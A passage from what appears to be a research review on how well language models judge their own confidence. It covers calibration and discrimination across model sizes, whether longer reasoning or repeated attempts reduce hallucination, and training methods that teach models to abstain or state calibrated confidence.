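This kind of calibration error can also be corrected with little data. Platt scaling, fitted to 200 questions with known answers, cut the ECE of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters from 0.687 to 0.030 on ARC. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides the log odds of each confidence by a constant, reduced it only to 0.262. It can lower a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below, and this model was right on only 25.5% of the questions. Platt scaling avoids this limit because it can also shift every confidence up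 or down. But even after Platt scaling, the model's AUROC was 0.516, so its confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved with size in the Qwen2.5 family, but only from about 0.5 to 0.65. The Llama models showed almost no improvement, and a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of ARC questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509.

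To test how useful such confidence is in practice, Shen looked for a cut-off at which a model would be wrong on at most 20% of the questions it answered. The procedure accepted a cut-off only if the 200 labelled questions gave 95% confidence in that limit, assuming later questions came from the same source. It found one for 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test. On ARC, the largest Qwen2.5 model answered 99.8% of the questions and was wrong on 8.1% of them. Because the cut-off rejected almost no questions, this error rate was due almost entirely to the model's greater knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the same model had to decline 56% of the questions to reduce its error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%, and it lost about half of its right answers as a result.

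These results cover small, compressed models that run on a laptop, and only multiple-choice questions. Rewording the prompt made little difference in the three models that Shen retested.

### Lower uncertainty is not better calibration

Ou and colleagues describe the fall in estimated uncertainty as a possible scaling law. Their claim covers the four small Qwen3 and Llama models, whose internals they could read. Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the model becomes more confident where it is right, or if it was too cautious before. A model that became surer of everything, including its mistakes, would also have lower uncertainty.

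Their detailed results for trivia show how differently calibration and discrimination can move. Each cell gives the smaller model's value, then the larger model's.

| Source of confidence | Qwen3 AUROC | Qwen3 ECE | Llama 3.2 AUROC | Llama 3.2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Stated percentage | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.44 |
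| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

With P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true, the larger Qwen3 model was far better at ranking its answers by likely correctness but slightly worse calibrated. The larger Llama model was better calibrated, but its ranking was no better than chance. With the probability of the whole answer as the confidence measure, the larger Llama model was worse at both ranking and calibration. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, ranked answers better in the larger model of each family, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.75 in Qwen3 and from 0.77 to 0.81 in Llama.

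Ou and colleagues also report that methods in which a model judges itself work about 7% to 10% better in the larger model of each family. The trivia results support this for Qwen3 but not for Llama. Shen's data contain a similar split, so the difference is less likely to be an accident of one experiment. Neither study identifies the cause, which could be the pretraining text, the post-training or how each family responds to the prompt.

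### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Hager and colleagues controlled for accuracy by keeping only MMLU-Pro questions on which their three models agreed. This left each model with the same 780 right answers and 656 wrong ones. They then scored a probe that estimated each model's confidence from its activations. The probe's Brier score rose sharply from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter model, then slightly to the 14-billion-parameter model.

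On the full test, with probes that read the model's state after it answered, the largest model had the best Brier score, 0.265 compared with 0.423 for the smallest. But the largest model answered 68% of the questions correctly and the smallest 37%, so an equally overconfident probe would have scored much better on the larger model. Shen describes this effect, and matching the models' accuracy reversed their order.

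The reversal is weak evidence that size itself harms self-assessment. It comes from only three models, each from a different family, and the Brier score can't show whether calibration or discrimination got worse. Hager and colleagues also trained the probes on 1,000 easy questions, and every model got more than 90% of them right. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes on such questions, so its probe has fewer examples of uncertainty to learn from.

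A second experiment in the same study supports that explanation. The researchers trained other probes on versions of the models with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so makes it err more often. When they applied these probes to the original models, the Brier scores no longer rose steadily with model size. If larger models had weaker internal signs of doubt, these probes should have done poorly on them too. More likely, developers need difficult questions, or a substitute for them, to train a probe for a capable model.

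### Discrimination across sizes

Pandey and colleagues tested two sizes in each of two families of reasoning models. The table averages AUROC over their three tests.

| Model | Stated percentage | Semantic entropy | Hedging plus stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.646 | 0.730 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.788 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
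| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 0.838 | 0.765 | 0.841 |

In both families, the larger model's stated percentage separated right answers from wrong ones better than the smaller model's on every test. Each test had at most 300 questions, so any single difference could be chance, but six out of six in the same direction is fairly convincing. Semantic entropy changed much less consistently with model size. For GPT-OSS, it improved on graduate science questions and got worse on the other two tests.

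Kapikiran and colleagues found no such rise. They had models judge free-form answers in several ways, some using a single answer and others comparing four answers or offering "none of the above" as an option. With the best method for each model, AUROC on MMLU rose as models got smaller, from 0.62 for GPT-4.1 to 0.72 for Ministral 3, even though GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral 3.

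Taking the best of nine methods makes the models look more alike than they do with any one method. With P(True) alone, GPT-OSS-120B had an AUROC of 0.50 or 0.51 on all three sets of questions, no better than chance. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, the same model's stated percentage reached 0.83 to 0.85. Those tests used different questions and had the model reason before writing a number, whereas P(True) is read from the model's probability for a single letter. With a gap this large on one model, small differences between models are weak evidence of an effect of size.

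All five models in Kapikiran and colleagues' study also come from different families or training methods. The researchers chose them so that size and training would not rise together within a single series, but differences in training can then hide any effect of size. GPT-OSS-120B graded every answer, including its own, which may have affected its results. The finding is good evidence that a small model can rank its answers about as well as a much larger one, but weak evidence that enlarging a given model would leave its ranking unchanged.

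AUROC is hard to compare across models because each model makes its own set of errors. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It is equally confident about the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and clearly unsure about the other 20. Its AUROC is 0.75. If a larger version learns the answers to the 20 questions the smaller one was unsure about, and nothing else changes, it makes half as many errors. But it is confident about all of them, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. If it instead learned the answers to the 20 questions the smaller one got wrong with confidence, its AUROC would rise to 1.

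Using agreement among repeated answers to trivia questions, Ou and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 0.76 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The larger model may answer most common questions correctly, leaving mainly mistakes that it repeats every time, which agreement does not reveal. On school maths, the same measure gave 0.68 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.52 for the small model, so which model scores higher depends on the task.

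Larger models' stated confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in the Qwen and GPT-OSS families but not in Llama, and no experiment has isolated the reason. It's also unclear whether size would help or harm this ability if a developer kept the training method fixed and compared models on the same right and wrong answers. These studies include no two models from the same family above 120 billion parameters.

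### What recognising an invented species shows

Nearly all of the strongest models seem to be cautious about claiming knowledge of species that don't exist. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation* reports a test of 57 language models on 200 invented two-part species names. Frontier systems claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of at most one name (0.5%), while the weakest models did so for about 65% of them. If answers that a model labelled as limited also count as fabrication, the rates range from about 0.5% to 92%.

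The project's main score gives three points for declining, two for an answer marked as limited, one for an intermediate answer and none for a claim of extensive knowledge. A model that declined every question would get the maximum. The test also needs real species, with credit for answering questions about them, to show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

Even then, an invented name is an easy case, because the model only has to detect that the name is unfamiliar, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does through its "known entity" features. It doesn't have to determine whether the species exists. The name of a real species that biologists described last month would be just as unfamiliar, and the model should decline to answer in both cases.

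Most gaps in a model's knowledge are less obvious than a name it has never seen. A model may have seen the name of a real bacterium hundreds of times without learning the bacterium's optimal growth temperature. A test of invented names can't show whether the model would notice that gap, and the models Fan and colleagues tested tended to guess about obscure real items.

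## Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and self-correction

Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, can serve either remedy, because the model can use it to find an answer it would otherwise miss or to judge one it already has. More of it doesn't always help, since extra reasoning can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

### Four uses of test-time compute

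The most common use of extra compute at inference is to generate a longer chain of reasoning. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so later steps can build on earlier ones. The model can also try an alternative or revise an earlier step. Developers control the length with an effort setting or a token budget. Some researchers lengthen the chain by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop.

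A model can also answer the same question several times and take the majority answer. This makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong. If only two answers are plausible and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 15 attempts is right 79% of the time. If it gives the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. The spread of the answers also indicates the model's uncertainty, and semantic entropy is based on this spread.

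The other two uses start from a finished answer. The model can check the answer, as in the P(True) method, and can then revise it. A check can lead the model to abstain even if it has no better answer, but a revision helps only if the new answer is right.

### Questions of pure recall

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models from 2025 without search. They used SimpleQA, a set of questions that resemble web searches, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most models to answer only when sure. They left this instruction out for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when given it.

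The researchers tested whether reasoning helps at all by comparing six models with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for the GPT-5 models) and with a modest amount of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | FRAMES right | FRAMES wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
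| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |

Reasoning helped most on FRAMES, where a model may have stored every fact it needs but still has to combine them. It also doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA. GPT-5 attempted more of those questions and was right on 74% of its attempts, up from 45%, so some stored facts evidently take a few steps to recall.

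Reasoning had a different effect on Qwen3-8B, improving only its decisions about when to answer. With the extra computation, its accuracy on SimpleQA stayed about the same, but its wrong answers fell by more than half because it abstained far more often.

Beyond this modest amount, more reasoning added little knowledge. When o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA often rose with more reasoning, by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For GPT-5-mini, this increase reversed over a third of the 42-point drop in errors that some reasoning had produced.

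Most of the new errors came from models attempting more questions. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high reasoning effort, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were exceptions. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, and 93% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small budget sometimes cut the reasoning off before the model reached an answer, so it abstained.

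Zhao and colleagues suspect that long reasoning causes something like confirmation bias. In one chain, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005" as the year of an award, made up supporting details and ended "fairly sure". They also found that, on SimpleQA questions the model got wrong, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the answer first appeared after roughly three times as many tokens, but most of the extra reasoning came after that point. The example fits their explanation, but they did not test whether removing the invented details would stop the errors.

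According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, models that reasoned more on the HalluHard benchmark wrote longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error.

### Why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. However long a model reasons and however many samples it draws, everything it writes comes from the question and the trained model. If neither contains information about the answer, the output can't contain any. For a fact with m equally likely answers, this gives

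**error rate ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m**

where I is the information that the trained model holds about the answer, and abstentions count as errors. For a birthday that the training text never mentioned, I is 0 and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a guess is actually wrong 99.7% of the time. If the model has stored the date completely, I equals ln 365 and the bound allows perfect accuracy.

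This limit doesn't apply to multiplication or proofs, because the question itself determines the answer. The model only has to learn a general method, and more reasoning gives it more room to apply that method. Many questions require both reasoning and stored facts. The Pink Floyd question, for example, takes a little reasoning and two facts, and no amount of reasoning will produce the right album if the model never learned when Picasso died.

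Search removes the limit by supplying new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 difficult research questions and varied its test-time compute. With a search tool, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

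Voting over 15 attempts was safer than longer reasoning. It reduced wrong answers in all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5-mini and more than 15 for a distilled Qwen model. It seldom raised accuracy much, and the largest gain on SimpleQA was about 4 points. Of the GPT-5-mini errors that voting removed on that test, 74% became abstentions and 26% became right answers. For Qwen3-8B, 97% became abstentions. This is what one would expect if a model sometimes replies "I don't know" and otherwise guesses differently each time, because "I don't know" can then be the most common reply.

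### Checking and revising an answer

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as a tool's output or a comment from someone who knows the answer. Revising without it sometimes made their results worse.

Simple arithmetic shows how a second look can do harm. Let a be a model's accuracy before revision, f the share of wrong answers that it fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

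**accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a) × f − a × s**

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then revises its answers. If it fixes 20% of its wrong answers, it gains 4 right answers, but if it also spoils 5% of its right ones, it loses 4. The more accurate the model was at the start, the fewer errors it has to fix and the more right answers it can spoil. It therefore needs to distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough to revise mainly the wrong ones.

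Checking helps most when it is easier than producing the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Programmers can likewise test a program faster than they can write it. Checking a date of birth from memory is no easier than producing it, because the model relies on the same memory for both. The check may still reveal doubt, since P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, separates right answers to trivia from wrong ones better than chance. The model can then withdraw the date, but it usually has no better one to offer.

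Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in models' mathematical reasoning and let the models continue. The models often corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by continuing with the right value without comment. Even models not trained in long reasoning did this, so Silver and colleagues argue that reasoning training strengthens an existing ability.

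The two findings are compatible. A planted error may stand out because the model would often have been unlikely to write it. A model's own error is something it rated as likely a moment earlier, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models have trouble rejecting answers for this reason. The rate of recovery from planted errors therefore probably overstates how often a model would catch its own.

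Researchers have also trained models to revise their answers. In Google DeepMind's SCoRe method, published in 2024, a model answers a question twice, and reinforcement learning rewards the second answer, with a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right one. Without the bonus, a model could earn the reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it. SCoRe needs questions with known answers during training, but no outside feedback in use. A 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, describes a method that trains self-judgement instead of revision. It ranks a model's replies for preference training partly by how well the model judged its own performance.

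### Reasoning training and abstention

In 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning models appeared to hallucinate more than an older one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The first two columns below come from the card's table, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The other two are calculated assuming both rates are shares of all questions, which OpenAI's description leaves unclear. All numbers are percentages.

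| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Share of questions not answered correctly that it answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 30 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 75 |

On this reading, o3 knew more than o1 but answered nearly everything, so it added more wrong answers than right ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, o3 outscores o1 only when L is below about 0.7. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. That can't explain o3's additional wrong answers, because o3 had the highest accuracy of the three models.

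All three are reasoning models, so their PersonQA results can't show the effect of adding reasoning training to a model that had none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares models with and without that training. The researchers assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers counted asking for clarification or correcting the premise as abstention, as well as saying "I don't know".

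Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. It fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. The average drop was 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly in both pairs, from 0.78 to 0.81 and from 0.75 to 0.80. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

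One multiple-choice question was about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding when it was 3 metres above the ground, but it gave neither the ladder's length nor any other speed. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and tried several values, then chose one of the four options anyway.

Other results in the same study suggest that the size of the loss depends on how developers train the model. The last stage of post-training for the open Tülu models, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered abstention recall by only one point in the 70-billion-parameter version and two points in the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. The test may also have disadvantaged s1.1, because the researchers ended its reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:", which invite a definite reply.

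Giving s1.1 a larger token budget made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one set of unanswerable maths problems it abstained less. Raising o1's effort setting had no consistent effect. On incomplete graduate science questions, its abstention recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. The number of parameters made little difference to Llama 3.1, which scored 0.66 with 8 billion, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

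Both kinds of model abstained more often when given a longer system prompt, which instructed them to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask about unclear questions. The prompt caused few needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this cures a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that abstains on the right questions when told to must be able to recognise at least some of those questions.

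These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, declined about 37% of the SimpleQA questions at low effort without being told to abstain. This shows that a model trained to reason can still abstain often, though SimpleQA contains no questions with missing information.

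### Confidence after reasoning

Reasoning tends to make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with versions that did not reason at length. Each model answered questions and placed its confidence in each answer in one of ten bands. The reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

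Greater accuracy can't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of the GLM-4 model was right 57% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary version. Yet the reasoning version had lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of one model's reasoning and asked it to answer again. The table shows the results on trivia, where the model's accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%.

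| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words of doubt such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered more than explicitly thinking about confidence. Part of this effect comes from the edit itself, which left only the steps that supported the final answer, and a one-sided argument would naturally make a model more confident. Removing words of doubt made the model overconfident. It then stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence, but those two levels separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the original range had.

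Three worked examples of this style of thinking improved the confidence estimates of models without reasoning training. In the ordinary GLM-4 model, they raised AUROC on trivia from 0.631 to 0.796. But forcing reasoning models to continue with "Wait" did not reliably help. Even the reasoning models seldom stated a confidence below 55%, so they remained overconfident on harder questions.

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, studied how longer reasoning affects whether a model answers. They gave two 32-billion-parameter models 30 competition maths problems and allowed between 500 and 8,000 reasoning tokens for each. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens and discarded answers below a cut-off. With more reasoning tokens, the models solved more problems, and R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers rose. More right answers therefore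 passed a strict cut-off. The share of accepted answers that were right sometimes fell, because the models were answering more of the problems.

When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer gained, a cut-off of 0.95 greatly improved the scores of both models, R1-32B and s1-32B. They did about equally well when they answered everything, but with the cut-off, R1-32B did much better at large budgets. With only 30 problems, one answer changes accuracy by more than 3 points, so the exact curves are unreliable. Competition maths is also the most favourable case for extra reasoning, and the result provides little evidence about recall.

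### The gap between judging and acting

These findings seem to conflict, since reasoning training improved stated confidence but reduced abstention. Both effects appeared in descendants of Qwen2.5 32B, with stated confidence improving in the reasoning model whose chains Yoon and colleagues edited and abstention falling in the s1.1 model in *AbstentionBench*. But the tasks differed. Yoon and colleagues used answerable questions and explicitly asked for a confidence, while Kirichenko and colleagues used many unanswerable questions and left the models to abstain unprompted. A model may have a usable confidence estimate and still not act on it.

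Several studies support this explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their automated judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of doubt, although the final answers were still definite. Some of that doubt was uninformative, because the models also expressed it on questions they should have answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, tested how well 12 leading models and 460 people monitored their uncertainty, acted on it and learned from feedback. Accuracy did not predict skill at these tasks, and highly accurate models often approved their own errors.

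*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, found that recent leading models can base decisions on their confidence. It attributes some of the differences between models to their decision thresholds. A well-calibrated model that answers whenever its confidence is above 20% will make many errors that it rated as likely, even though its confidence fully determines whether it answers. Instructing it to answer only at higher confidence could fix this, but would not help a model whose final answer ignored its confidence. A tester can tell the two apart by checking whether the questions a model declines are the ones on which its confidence is lowest.

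Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, propose a "metacognitive harness" for test-time compute. A harness is software that runs around a model and can make decisions on its behalf. The cut-off that Jurayj and colleagues used is a simple example, since their code withheld doubtful answers and the models didn't have to decide when to abstain. The other approach is to train the model to act on its own uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests the hypothesis that models already have a weak internal signal of when their answers are uncertain, and that training connects this signal to their stated confidence and their decisions to hand a question over.

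## Training models to abstain and to state their confidence

Software around a model can withhold its doubtful answers, but developers can also train the model itself to decline questions or state its confidence. What the model learns depends on how they score its replies, and under the most common scoring rule, "I don't know" never scores better than a guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses "10 September" for 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and will outscore a model that always abstains.

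Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any question graded simply right or wrong, because whatever a model believes about the answer, some reply has at least a small chance of being right. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than abstaining.

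Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores shape models because developers use the scores to choose training data, algorithms and architectures. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. Developers can also accept a slightly lower score, as OpenAI did for accuracy on SimpleQA when it released GPT-5-mini.

The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, where the score is the training signal. In reasoning training, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. This may help explain Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models abstained less often on unanswerable questions after reasoning training.

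### Telling models the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess when guessing is useful and abstain when errors are heavily penalized.

They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, using the double-answer check described earlier. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows each model's average score per question without the check, then with it. At penalty 0 the score is accuracy, and at penalty 1 a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds.

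| Model | Rule unstated, penalty 0 | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

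When the rule is unstated, the share of wrong answers is the first column minus the second. The check cut this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Across the four models, it removed 10 to 32 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 3 to 13 right ones. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it would lower every model's score in a ranking by accuracy.

With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy, but the gain in accuracy has a different cause. Abstaining is pointless at penalty 0, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. A developer who cared only about accuracy could use that prompt without stating any rule.

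Stating the rule without the check also helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 at penalty 1. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

Without the check, all four models were overconfident enough to score below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The choice of questions may exaggerate this overconfidence, since a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can look overconfident on questions that researchers chose because similar models got them wrong.

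Kalai and colleagues warn that the experiment was not a controlled comparison of the four models, which ran at default settings without tuning or adjustment for cost. They chose the double-answer check for its simplicity, and other techniques may work better. They concede that tests with no stated rule are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. The experiment changed only the prompts and the procedure around the models, so it can't show whether developers would train more cautious models if benchmarks adopted stated rules.

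### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to change the example answers it learns from. R-Tuning, a 2023 method, does this with labelled questions. In a version that later researchers tested, developers have the model answer each training question and check its answers against the correct ones. They then fine-tune it to repeat its answer where it was right and say "I'm not sure" where it was wrong.

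This requires a correct answer for every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced the labels with the model's own token probabilities. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question, and software records the average log probability of the answer's tokens.
2. The researchers rank the questions by this average and pick a cut-off.
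3. They fine-tune the model to say "I'm not sure" below the cut-off and to repeat its own answer above it.

They trained six small models on 700 trivia questions and tested them on 700 others about different people and things. The table compares both methods at roughly equal coverage. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the original models answered every question.

| Model | Answers wrong, original | Answers wrong, trained with labels | Answers wrong, trained without labels | Coverage, trained without labels | Right answers per 100 questions, before → after |
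|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 29 → 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 41 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 56 → 32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 24 → 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 34 → 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 42 → 16 |

The two methods reduced errors by about the same amount. The margins of error overlap for every model, though Asaria and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove the methods are equally effective. Training harder on the doubtful questions, instead of teaching the model to decline them, did not reduce hallucination.

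The last column shows how much these models over-abstain. The two larger Llama models kept about 57% of their right answers, and Qwen3 4B kept about a fifth. Asaria and colleagues report that the method prevented about seven errors for every right answer it lost, but that ratio can't hold in these settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, abstaining removed about 38 wrong answers and 24 right ones per 100 questions. For a fair comparison, the researchers matched coverage to that of the labelled method, which abstained a great deal. A looser cut-off would keep more right answers but also more wrong ones.

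High-confidence errors limit this method. Asaria and colleagues found that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with a probability too high for the cut-off to catch. This figure must also come from a looser setting, because at the coverage in the table no model answered more than about 7% of the questions wrongly. The method also trains the model to repeat these errors, because it treats high-probability answers as good examples. A method that used labels would at least train the model to decline those questions.

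### Separate rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning lets developers reward good decisions about when to answer without writing the replies themselves. TruthRL, a 2025 method, gives different rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. If these are 1, 0 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The developer fixes that threshold during training, so users who need more caution get the same policy as users who need more answers.

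Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to handle every confidence threshold. For each maths problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t). In theory, the best policy under this reward is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t.

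The model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did not learn this policy. It refused at nearly the same rate whatever the stated threshold. It declined too many problems even at a threshold of zero, where it should have answered them all, and was often less accurate than a model trained with the standard reward. At the strictest threshold it still made mistakes. Wu and colleagues think the constantly changing penalty made the training signal too noisy. The experiments were preliminary, and a larger model or longer training might do better, but they show that stating the scoring rule and rewarding a model accordingly may not be enough to make it follow the rule.

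### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Another option is to have the model always answer, state a confidence, and earn a reward that depends on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets c to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

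**c − (q − c)²**

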